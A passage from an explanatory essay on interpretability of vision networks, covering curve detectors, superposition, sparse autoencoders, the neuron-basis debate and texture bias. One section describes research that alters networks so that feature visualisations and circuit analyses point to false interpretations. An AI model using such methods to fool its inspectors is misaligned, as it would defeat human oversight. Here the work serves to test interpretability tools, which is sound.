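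For the last test, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, used what they had learned from the weights to build a small network by hand. Its units responded approximately as the learned ones do to drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations. The algorithm they had identified can therefore produce these responses, rather than only seeming to explain them. But they compared the two networks side by side. A stricter test, in the spirit of causal abstraction, would replace the learned units in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones and check whether the later layers still worked.

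### When synthesised images mislead

Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualisation establishes a causal link between the synthesised image and the unit's activation, because everything in the image is there to raise that activation. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that this link may provide no information about how the unit responds to photographs.

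Geirhos and colleagues built a circuit of six units into InceptionV1 to demonstrate this. It starts with a unit that responds to feathers, another that responds to donuts and a small classifier trained to distinguish photographs from synthesised images. The classifier's output blocks the donut signal when the input is a photograph and the feather signal when it is a synthesised image. A final unit passes on the remaining signal. This unit responds to feathers in photographs, but feature visualisation produces a picture of a donut for it. With the same method, they could make feature visualisation produce an arbitrary picture, such as the Mona Lisa, for every unit in the last layer. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a different network nearly identical without changing its accuracy.

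They also tested the original, unmodified InceptionV1. They synthesised an image for each category in the last layer and compared the activity it caused in earlier layers with the activity that photographs caused. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised images scored close to 0, so a synthesised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be.

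Geirhos and colleagues also proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, knowing which inputs activate it most and least is not enough to reliably predict its activation on other inputs. Suppose an image has a single pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1. One unit computes x and another computes x¹⁰. Both have their minimum at 0 and their maximum at 1, so feature visualisation gives the same result for each. But at a brightness of 0.8, the first unit's activation is 0.8 and the second's is about 0.11.

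They recommend using synthesised images to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other evidence. Photographs can mislead too. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes a way to alter a network so that both the synthesised images and the most strongly activating photographs suggest the wrong interpretation, and extends the attack to whole circuits.

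These results weaken the case for curve detectors less than one might expect. The comparison between synthesised images and photographs used units in the last layer, and there are far fewer layers below a curve unit in which the two kinds of image could be processed differently. The evidence from drawn curves and from the weights does not depend on feature visualisation, but the attribution displays do, which is another reason to be careful about the subtle curves they seemed to reveal.

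### Who decides that it is a curve?

Even if every image is reliable, a more philosophical doubt remains about which concept a network has learned. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) argues that identifying the concept requires human interpretation. Räz distinguishes between a concept's extension, which is everything it applies to, and its meaning. Researchers see only part of the extension, such as a set of photographs that excite a unit, and many meanings fit the same set. Quine's translator faces the same difficulty in working out what "gavagai" means. In one case, a research group reported that a network had learned the concept "airplane" while learning to classify airfields and hangars. Räz replies that the network may have picked out a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane.

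Automating the choice does not solve the problem. That research group's method compares the image regions that excite a unit with a fixed list of concepts and chooses the best match, so it cannot find the right concept if the list omits it. Räz compares this to Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best available explanation may only be the best of a bad lot.

Räz's partial remedy is robustness analysis, in which researchers compare methods with different weaknesses and trust a result more if the methods agree. Cammarata and colleagues had already argued much the same: "If every perspective shows the same story, it's unlikely we're missing something big."

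Agreement between the methods is stronger evidence when the methods are more independent. The people who labelled the photographs and drew the test images already suspected that the units detected curves, and chose to vary properties of curves, such as radius and orientation. If the units also respond to something nobody thought to draw, these tests could all miss it. Examining the weights is less vulnerable to this problem because the weights determine the response to every input. But calling a pattern of weights a curve detector depends on having interpreted the units in 3a correctly, which depends on having interpreted the layer before. This chain of interpretations is short for curve units, ending at the pixels, but much longer for a dog-head unit, and each step adds another chance of error.

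The curve units respond slightly more if short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues call this combing and offer several explanations. Many curved objects have such lines, including spoked wheels and clocks with marks around the rim, so the preference may help the network detect them. It could also help detect fur, or it could be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector. "Curve" is an incomplete description of what the unit is for if the preference helps with wheels and clocks, but a complete one if the extra response is just a defect left by the way the unit is built. Showing the unit more images would not settle this, because both explanations predict the same responses.

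### A curve in the image or in the scene

People who agree on what a unit responds to can still disagree about what it represents. Its activity could represent a curve in the image, a curved boundary in the scene, or just the exact mathematical property of the pixel values that the network computes. One way to choose is to apply the rule from the debate over Marr's theory and pick the content that helps to explain the system's success.

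InceptionV1's task is to classify photographs, which it does with about 69% accuracy, far above chance. Photographs like those in ImageNet are the natural choice for its normal environment. This excludes drawings of isolated arcs, so a curve unit's very large responses to them show what it is sensitive to but are not examples of success. The curve units contribute to classification by detecting curves that later units use to recognize circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

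The table shows how the three contents would classify the unit's activity in different situations. The last row is hypothetical.

| What activates the unit | Curve in the image | Curved boundary in the scene | Exact property of the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rim of a clock | accurate | accurate | accurate |
| a straight pole that looks bent because of the lens | accurate | mistaken | accurate |
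| an arc drawn by a computer | accurate | mistaken | accurate |
| faint noise with no visible curve | mistaken | mistaken | accurate |

If the unit's content is the exact pixel property it computes, the unit can never be wrong. Cammarata and colleagues could not call it fragile, since a sudden drop in activation would be the correct value for a slightly different image. The drop is a defect only if the unit is supposed to respond similarly to curves that look alike. A curve is also a pattern in the pixel values, but it is much simpler than the unit's full formula, and it was enough for researchers to predict the unit's responses to new drawings and build a working imitation. Egan could still call the word "curve" a gloss. But researchers depend on the gloss much more here than with Marr's filter, because the formula for a learned unit is too long to fit on one line, so they need the gloss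 to describe what the mechanism does.

Choosing between the image and the scene is harder, but "curve in the image" best explains the curve units' contribution. The labels name objects, and curves in photographs are useful largely because objects have curved boundaries. This favours the scene, for the same reason that Visua's state represented an edge and not a pattern on the retina. However, the network does not have to get from pixels to objects in one step. A later unit that detects spirals can use a printed spiral as well as a snail's shell, and the curve units help it detect both by indicating where the curves are in the picture. Flat drawings also excite the curve units very strongly.

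One layer later, a unit called 4a:406 seems at first to detect upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, and Cammarata and colleagues think it is better described as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions. They present this as an example of how interpretation can be subjective, because a researcher studying this layer has to judge whether a unit represents an abstract shape or an object. But there is a reason to prefer their description. If the unit represents a round rim seen from above, its responses at all three angles can be correct, and they help the network to recognise cups, whereas two of them would be errors if it represented an upward curve in the image.

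### From ten units to one loop

Later work has confirmed the curve detectors and shifted the account of what represents curves from individual units to directions in a layer's activity. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for detectors at the orientations the ten known units don't cover. Gorton used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that describes a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Some of these directions matched the known curve units, and others responded to curves in the missing orientations. Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into one direction for each curve and a third that still responded to both. When Gorton made the description sparser, the third direction responded less and the other two responded more, which suggests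 that the unit mixes two curve detectors.

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in several other convolutional networks, including some trained on photographs of places, though they described this evidence as anecdotal. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends the finding to a vision transformer. Directions in the transformer's second layer each respond most strongly to curves at a certain angle, and together they cover all angles. This repeats one of the original tests, which measured responses to curves of different orientations, in a network without a convolutional design.

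In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, propose a larger revision. They think the separate detectors are fragments of a single structure. Their method looks for small groups of directions, called blocks, instead of individual directions. In InceptionV1, one block was active for curves of every orientation. As they rotated a drawn curve through a full circle, the block's contribution to the layer's activity moved along a closed loop.

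They described this loop as a sum of circular motions at different speeds. At orientation θ, the first component has the coordinates (cos θ, sin θ), the second (cos 2θ, sin 2θ) and the third (cos 3θ, sin 3θ), each multiplied by its own size. For opposite curves at 30 and 210 degrees, the first component has opposite values, but the second has the same value because doubling the angles gives 60 and 420 degrees, which are the same direction. The second component therefore represents orientation without distinguishing opposite curves, which Fel and colleagues use to explain why some curve units respond to both. The important result is that so few components are needed, since a sum with enough of them can describe any loop. The first three account for 89% of the variance (59%, 18% and 12%), although the block had room for 16 dimensions.

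On this account, a researcher who interprets a single unit is interpreting only part of the representational vehicle. The activation of 3b:379 alone is ambiguous, since a perfect curve that is slightly rotated and a flawed curve in the preferred orientation can produce the same value. The position on the loop depends on the activity of many units, so it can distinguish orientations that produce the same activation in one unit. A single unit can be active when there is no suitable curve, whereas a position on the loop can also be wrong about the orientation by some amount, for example by indicating 50 degrees for a curve at 30 degrees.

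Fel and colleagues attribute the separate directions that sparse autoencoders find to the method, not the network. The ten units, however, are physically separate parts of the calculation, and later layers apply a weight to each one. The loop describes what these units do together. Whether it is also the representational vehicle depends on how later layers use it. If they respond to position around the whole loop, the joint pattern has the content "a curve at this orientation". If a later unit uses only one stretch of the loop, the old description of separate curve detectors may still be right for that unit.

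## Sparse features in vision transformers: which part of the network does the representing

If the loop of activity as a whole represents curves, a researcher who names InceptionV1's units one at a time is naming only parts of the representation. Vision transformers raise the same problem in two places. The first is the residual stream, the running total that forms as every layer adds its results to each patch's vector. The second is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network in each layer whose internal units researchers call the transformer's neurons. A meaning could belong to a single neuron, a direction that combines many neurons, or a direction in the residual stream.

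### More properties than units

Polysemanticity is the observation that one unit responds to several apparently unrelated things. Neuroscientists were already discussing it in animals in the 1960s. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this observation from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. Under superposition, a network represents more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction, and these directions overlap.

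Suppose a layer's state is only two numbers, which may be negative, but it must represent three properties: wheels, fur and grass. The network can use three directions spaced evenly around a circle, with (1, 0) for wheels, (−0.5, 0.87) for fur and (−0.5, −0.87) for grass. A later unit detects a property by taking the dot product of the state with that property's direction and replacing a negative result with zero. For a photograph that shows only wheels, the state is (1, 0). The dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the wheel unit becomes active, which is correct. If the photograph shows wheels and fur, the state is (0.5, 0.87), and both units are active at half strength. If it shows all three, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost.

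The scheme therefore works only if the properties rarely occur together, and it works better with more dimensions. Two random vectors of length 1 in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√768, or 0.04, so the space can hold thousands of directions with little interference between any two. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks trained on artificial data do store rare properties this way, but left open how far the result applies to full-sized networks.

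### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If a layer uses superposition, a researcher has to recover the directions from its activity. A sparse autoencoder, the tool with which Gorton found the missing curve detectors, learns a collection of k directions, called a dictionary, where k is usually several times the number of units. It converts the layer's activity h into k codes z, most of them zero, and rebuilds the activity from them:

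z = max(0, Eh + c)

ĥ = Dz + b

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, each of length 1. Training adjusts E, D, c and b to lower the loss

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ)

where the first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises large codes, which pushes most of them to zero. In a vision transformer, the autoencoder can process each patch's vector separately, so every direction comes with a map of where in the image it is active.

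For example, suppose a layer has two units whose activity for some photograph is (3, 4), and λ is 0.1. If the dictionary contains only the units' own directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the codes are 3 and 4 and the loss is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. If it also contains (0.6, 0.8), a single code of 5 gives the same reconstruction with a loss of 0.5. Reducing that code to 4.95 lowers the loss slightly more, because it adds a reconstruction error of 0.05² = 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005. Minimizing the loss therefore favors using one direction instead of two, with a code that slightly understates its strength.

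This preference is helpful if (0.6, 0.8) is how the network encodes some third property. But the arithmetic is the same if the first unit encodes red, the second encodes circular, and the photograph shows a red circle. With three colours and three shapes, a large enough dictionary might contain nine directions, one for each combination, even though the network uses three for colour and three for shape. In the limit, it could contain one direction for every image. A low loss therefore does not show that the dictionary's directions are the network's own vehicles.

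A second autoencoder might also find different directions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026), different teams that mapped the same language model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" could also respond to text with no religious connection. In vision, one autoencoder might divide the curve loop into eight directions and another into twelve, and neither would be wrong about the network, because its loop has no such divisions.

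### Testing directions on people

Interpretability researchers often say that directions are easier to understand than single units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested this claim with 560 participants in *Local vs Distributed Representations*. They used ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, and found directions by non-negative matrix factorisation. This method, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, approximates a table of activations as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries.

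The experiment began with 80 units from 43 layers. For each unit, the researchers took the 300 photographs that activated it most, described the layer's activity for those photographs with ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Each participant saw either units or directions. A trial showed nine images that strongly activated the unit or direction, nine that activated it least, and two more in the middle. The participant chose which of those two belonged with the strongly activating images, so guessing would be right half the time.

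| Images shown | Participants analysed | Correct for directions | Correct for single units |
|---|---|---|---|
| photographs | 138 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| photographs from similar categories | 133 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| photographs and synthesised images | 122 | 80.0% | 74.1% |

In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues chose weakly activating images from the same or related categories where they could. Otherwise, if all the weakly activating images showed monkeys, a participant could rule out a monkey without knowing what the other images had in common. The change appeared to widen the gap between directions and units, but the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant. Assuming that participants guessed when they missed the pattern, they recognised it in about 70% of trials with directions and 52% with units.

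The advantage of directions grew with depth, which makes sense if deeper units mix more complicated things. But the comparison somewhat favours directions. If a unit responds to cats and cars, the chosen direction might cover only the cats. The direction's images would then be more coherent than the unit's, but they would leave out its response to cars.

Colin and colleagues also set each unit or direction to zero and measured how much the network's score for the image fell. Outside the first block of layers, removing a direction lowered the score more than removing a unit. This supports the claim that the network uses the directions, but a direction usually spans many units, so removing it also disturbs more of the layer.

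They call their measure only a loose proxy for interpretability. It also can't be used to decide between rival accounts of what a direction represents. For example, photographs of long-legged brown animals look coherent whether the direction represents "horse" or "long-legged brown outline".

### The case for returning to neurons

Cammarata, who helped write *Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors*, now thinks the field gave up on single neurons too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the standard example of a polysemantic unit, the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts, detects the V-shaped outline they share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the unit also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Round shapes lower its activity, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks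 Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

Those cases are good evidence that the unit detects a V shape, because nobody would have predicted a response to a pool table from the cat-and-car description. But the unit may represent more than the V shape. The images that researchers synthesised to excite it contained whiskers and fur, which is evidence against calling it a detector of bare V shapes, just as the lack of clock hands was evidence against calling a curve unit a clock detector. Cammarata seems to have moved towards this view. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the revised essay says that the unit still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is what they share.

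Cammarata also revisits the evidence for superposition in *Zoom In*, where a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog units so that later layers could recover it. The dog units contain information about cars, but no later unit reads it from their combined activity, so the condition of use is not met.

Cammarata thinks the messy units deep in InceptionV1 have another cause: the network's design made its late layers learn badly. Almost none of the units in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata then trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used coarser categories, such as one unit for many kinds of car, rather than packing unrelated things together. This is direct evidence about vision, but it comes from convolutional networks rather than transformers.

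OpenAI's earlier study, *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* (2021), also favours single units. It examined a convolutional version of CLIP, a system OpenAI trained to match images with text, and found most of its neurons readily interpretable. One neuron responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider", and Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing. These have no shape in common, so a researcher who says the neuron represents a single thing has to mean something like "things to do with spiders".

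Most of the other recent evidence comes from language models. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function. Counting them separately is itself a choice about which part of the network does the representing. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do.

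In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked what a neuron contributes instead of what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" in two texts that look unrelated, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote one of the Gospels. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The method resembles Millikan's treatment of the frog, which looks for a signal's content in the mechanism that uses it.

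These percentages may not hold for vision transformers. A language model's neurons affect the choice of the next word, so researchers can describe what each neuron contributes by the words it affects. They have no equally convenient way to describe neurons in a network that outputs a category or a list of numbers. Image patches also vary continuously, unlike words, so it is harder to tell when two patches show the same thing.

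Both sides could be right about different parts of a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress is greatest, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) divides the network differently. It splits one polysemantic neuron into several "virtual" neurons according to which earlier parts of the network activate it, so on this method the vehicle is a neuron together with the route that activated it.

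### Choosing the vehicle and the content together

In the debate about Marr's filter, everyone agreed on which part of the system did the representing and argued about what it represented. An interpreter who can choose both will find a good match much more easily. Suppose a layer has 768 units and the interpreter picks 500 photographs. Unless the activity for one photograph is an exact linear combination of the activity for the others, then for any 250 of them, some direction has the value 1 for those 250 and 0 for the rest. The interpreter could call this direction a detector of anything those 250 photographs have in common. The match would be perfect, but it wouldn't help predict the direction's value for a new photograph.

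A researcher who uses a sparse autoencoder does not fit directions to labels in this way, but can still search a large dictionary for directions that look meaningful. Charitable interpretation makes the problem worse, because an interpreter who assumes that the system succeeds, and can also choose which parts to interpret, can explain away almost any apparent error by choosing a different direction.

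The network's arithmetic partly limits which of its parts can be treated as doing the representing. An MLP applies its non-linear step to each neuron separately, so the neurons are real divisions in the calculation. Rotating the activation space before that step and rotating it back afterwards would change what the network computes. The residual stream has no such divisions. Apart from some details of how transformers rescale their vectors, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and leave every output unchanged. Evidence that a particular direction in the stream represents something therefore has to come from the layers that use it, for example from an intervention showing that later layers respond to a change along that direction and not to equally large changes along others.

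The content attributed to a feature should be tested on cases that weren't used to choose it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of neurons in a Qwen language model and gave them to a second model. Using only a neuron's description, the second model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also removed the neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Random text is an easy comparison, as unrelated photographs would be for a vision feature. Predicting which images of foxes activate a dog feature would be harder and more informative.

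Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron has one meaning can depend on what counts as a single concept. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's standard is too loose. Cammarata, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *I Can See Everything*, says polysemanticity is "often more a claim about the observer than the neuron". The same is true of the claim that a neuron has one meaning if the observer can invent a category that covers every response. This objection doesn't apply to "V shape", because that category ruled out a snail's shell.

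An untrained copy of the network is as useful a baseline for sparse autoencoders as for probes, because the usual overall scores for an autoencoder often don't show whether its directions reflect anything the network learned. This may be because random layers preserve structure already in the data.

### Does only the whole network represent?

Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, doubts that either units or directions correspond to parts of the world. Duede accepts that networks contain representations in the functional sense, meaning internal states that affect behaviour or help to achieve a goal. The doubt is about the relational sense, in which a scientific model represents its target by corresponding to it. Nearly every term in a regression equation stands for some measured aspect of the target. A lattice gas is a simplified model of fluids that uses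 discrete time steps and a grid, so most of its parts match nothing in a real fluid, but the model as a whole reproduces large-scale flow. According to Duede, we have no good reason to think that trained networks are more like the regression than the lattice gas.

Part of Duede's argument concerns distributed representation. If every weight helps to represent every content, only the entire function represents any of them. Adding one training example, or just repeating the training, would change what every unit contributes. Someone who says contents are hard to find because they are distributed therefore also gives up the reason to expect them in particular units. Duede does not claim that all networks are distributed to this extent.

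Duede compares the effect to a Fourier transform, which describes a signal by the frequencies it contains. Changing any part of the signal affects the whole description, but each number in it still has an exact meaning, namely how much of one frequency the signal contains. Being sensitive to every change therefore doesn't rule out having a definite content. How much changes when training is repeated is also partly an empirical question, and researchers have found curve detectors in several separately trained networks. In the language model that Tigges and colleagues studied, removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the loss by only 2.9%, so most neurons contribute little to any particular output.

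Duede's caution is better justified when scientists use a network to learn about its subject matter. In one case, researchers trained a network to predict the formation energy of materials, saw that its first layer grouped the chemical elements roughly as the periodic table does, and concluded that later layers represented interactions between elements. Duede replies that this inference assumes the representational contents it is supposed to establish. Even if a unit has the function of indicating horses, in Shea's sense, the network's internal structure may not be a reliable guide to how horses are built.

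### The strong feature hypothesis

Some research on sparse autoencoders relies on an assumption almost opposite to Duede's view. This assumption, the strong feature hypothesis, is that everything a network computes consists of operations on directions in activation space, and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand. A large enough catalogue of directions would then completely describe the network. The weaker claim that networks represent some things as directions has good support, because researchers can predictably change a language model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening one direction.

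Critics of the strong hypothesis doubt that the world divides into simple concepts for the directions to represent. "Dog" could be one concept or a combination of all the breeds, and a larger dictionary may divide it more finely. Some directions may also have a definite role in the computation without representing anything in the input. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times while processing an image needs a counter, but the counter doesn't represent anything in the image.

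A defender of the hypothesis can drop the requirement that people understand every meaning and keep the claim about directions. The curve loop is a problem for that version too, because orientation corresponds to a position on the loop rather than an amount along one direction. The defender can then treat the whole loop as one feature with several dimensions. This is reasonable, but each extension like this makes it harder to say what evidence would refute the hypothesis.

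Another objection, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, is that a system can have knowledge without storing it in any particular state. A chess program may prefer a move because a long search favoured it, without storing that reason anywhere. A convolutional network is a simpler example. It applies the same weights at every position, so it treats a snout in the corner of a photograph like a snout in the centre. It relies on the assumption that position doesn't matter, just as Marr's mechanisms rely on objects being rigid. No unit or direction represents this assumption, so even a complete catalogue of the network's features would leave it out.

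## Classifiers that use texture: content when the training cues come apart

A classifier can also rely on properties usually occurring together without having a feature that represents this regularity. Nearly every photograph of an elephant shows both its outline and its grey, wrinkled skin, so a feature that is active for elephants could be responding to either. Images that combine the skin of an elephant with the outline of another animal can show which one it is. If the feature responds to the skin, researchers then have to decide whether that response is an error.

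### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made such images artificially in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018). They call the properties that can identify an object "cues" and keep the word "feature" for what the network has learned. They started with 160 photographs of objects from 16 everyday categories and 48 images of textures, mostly close-ups of skin or fur and pictures of many identical objects side by side. All four networks they tested classified all of these images correctly.

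A technique called style transfer then gave each object the texture of another category. It changes the pixels of an image until the image causes roughly the same activity in a deep layer of a classifier as the object photograph does, which preserves the layout. At the same time, it makes certain sums match those for the texture image. For units i and j, the sum is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ aᵢ(p) aⱼ(p)

where aᵢ(p) is the activation of unit i at position p. Adding over all positions discards the information about where anything is. If one unit has the activations 2, 0 and 1 at three positions and another has 1, 0 and 3, the sum is 2 + 0 + 3 = 5, and it is still 5 if the three positions change places.

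The result was 1,280 images, including a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on one of the 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither cue. Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched one of the two cues. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these answers. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chose it in 22.1%, and GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, chose it in 31.2%. A network can therefore contain curve detectors and still usually answer by texture when shape and texture conflict.

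Training on ordinary photographs may encourage networks to rely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could combine information only within patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. Its top five answers still included the correct label for 70% of ImageNet photographs. They then used style transfer to repaint all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. On these images, the same kind of network included the correct label in its top five only 10% of the time. When an image's shape and texture indicated different categories, a ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs.

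### What a network prefers and what it needs

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They point out that the textures also carried colour and pieces of outline, and that style transfer spread them over the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A separate study, *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), supports the objection about backgrounds. It reports that removing the background texture raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did in the original test.

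Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the shape score doesn't measure how often a network names either cue. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets the same score, 80%, as one that names them in 80% and 20%. When convolutional networks could choose among all their labels instead of the 16 categories, their answers matched the shape in 4% of images and the texture in 21%, so most matched neither. Kim and colleagues then made cleaner images of each cue and measured how highly a network ranked the correct label. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 in the original test.

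Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of putting cues in conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into tiles and shuffling them. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall outline, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

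| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this dependence. However, a larger loss of accuracy may only mean that the shuffling did more damage to the image than the smoothing did. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They measured how well simple, hand-designed image statistics separate the categories, using the ratio J of the variation between categories to the variation within them. The damage that a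 transformation does is then

damage = 1 − J(transformed) / J(original)

If J falls from 4 to 3, for example, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues compared blurring with shape distortion at equal levels of damage. Blurring reduced accuracy more in all five convolutional networks, which suggests that they depend more on texture than on shape.

This reversal may come more from the choice of transformations than from the correction. Jiang and colleagues replaced the shuffled tiles with a smooth warping of the image, and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. Even at a single setting, before any matching for damage, the five networks kept on average 68% of their accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping. Blurring is also an imperfect way to remove texture because it softens outlines. Geirhos and colleagues found that the network they had trained to use shape was more vulnerable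 to blurring than the ordinary one, which would be unexpected if blurring removed only texture.

Jiang and colleagues also explain how the seemingly conflicting results can be compatible. Cue-conflict images test which cue a network follows when shape and texture disagree, while suppressing a cue tests how much ordinary recognition depends on it. A network that can recognise objects from either cue alone would lose little accuracy without texture, yet it could still follow texture in every conflict. Good evidence shows that older convolutional networks usually follow texture in stylised images, but this doesn't show that they ignore shape in ordinary photographs.

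### Models that combine vision and language

Newer systems follow shape more often. A vision-language model passes the output of a vision network, often CLIP, to a language model, which answers questions about the image. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the original conflict images to several of these models as multiple-choice questions. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 53% to 74% matched the shape, depending on the model. Rewording the question was enough to move one model's share between 49% and 72%. Instructions also affect people, who chose the shape 96% of the time normally and about 70% of the time when told to ignore it.

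The vision network's output in these models contains information about both cues, and most of the choice between them happens in the language model. In the cases where Gavrikov and colleagues could read the answer probabilities, the model gave nearly all the probability to one cue. A researcher who examined only the final answer would wrongly conclude that the other cue was absent from the system.

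Many models still recognise objects poorly from shape alone. In *BareBones*, Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora (2026) tested 26 vision-language models, including leading ones from 2025, on plain silhouettes. On pictures of 1,160 Pokémon, GPT-4.1 fell from 79% accuracy in colour to 49% on silhouettes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78% to 23%. But Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at about 27%, and on a set of thin objects, such as wire-like shapes, the average for open models fell by only one percentage point. The losses do not measure dependence on texture alone, because silhouettes also lack colour and all the lines inside the outline, and Baranwal and colleagues shrank their images to 200 pixels.

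Training with language seems to make vision networks rely more on shape. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in versions of CLIP, but they also found one in DINOv2, which learns from images alone. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still classify mostly by texture on a new set of conflict images, and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape.

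### Shortcuts

Texture is an example of a shortcut, a property that gives the right answers on images like the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location (stars and moons appeared in different places). A standard network learned to use location, but its accuracy on new pictures from the same source could not show which property it used.

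The problem can be serious in medicine. In 2020, several research groups reported that networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained a network the same way. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came mostly from figures in publications and from websites, and the other 112,120 came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

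The network did well on new X-rays from these sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from a hospital system in Spain. Maps of the regions that most affected its output often highlighted the laterality markers, the small letters that show which side of the body is which. The two sources used different styles of marker. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the prediction for each X-ray shifted towards the source of its new marker. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect.

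Poor performance at a new hospital is a useful warning, but a network could have performed well there without using the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could also detect a patient's sex and position in X-rays from both datasets. If either is related to the disease in both places, the network can use it as a shortcut in both.

### Twenty photographs in a thousand

A small example shows what training images can reveal about a feature. Suppose a network learns to distinguish cats from elephants using 1,000 photographs. In 980 of them, shape and texture agree. The other 20 show ten hairless cats with grey, wrinkled skin and ten elephants under fluffy blankets. A feature that raises the score for "elephant" could follow either cue or some combination of them:

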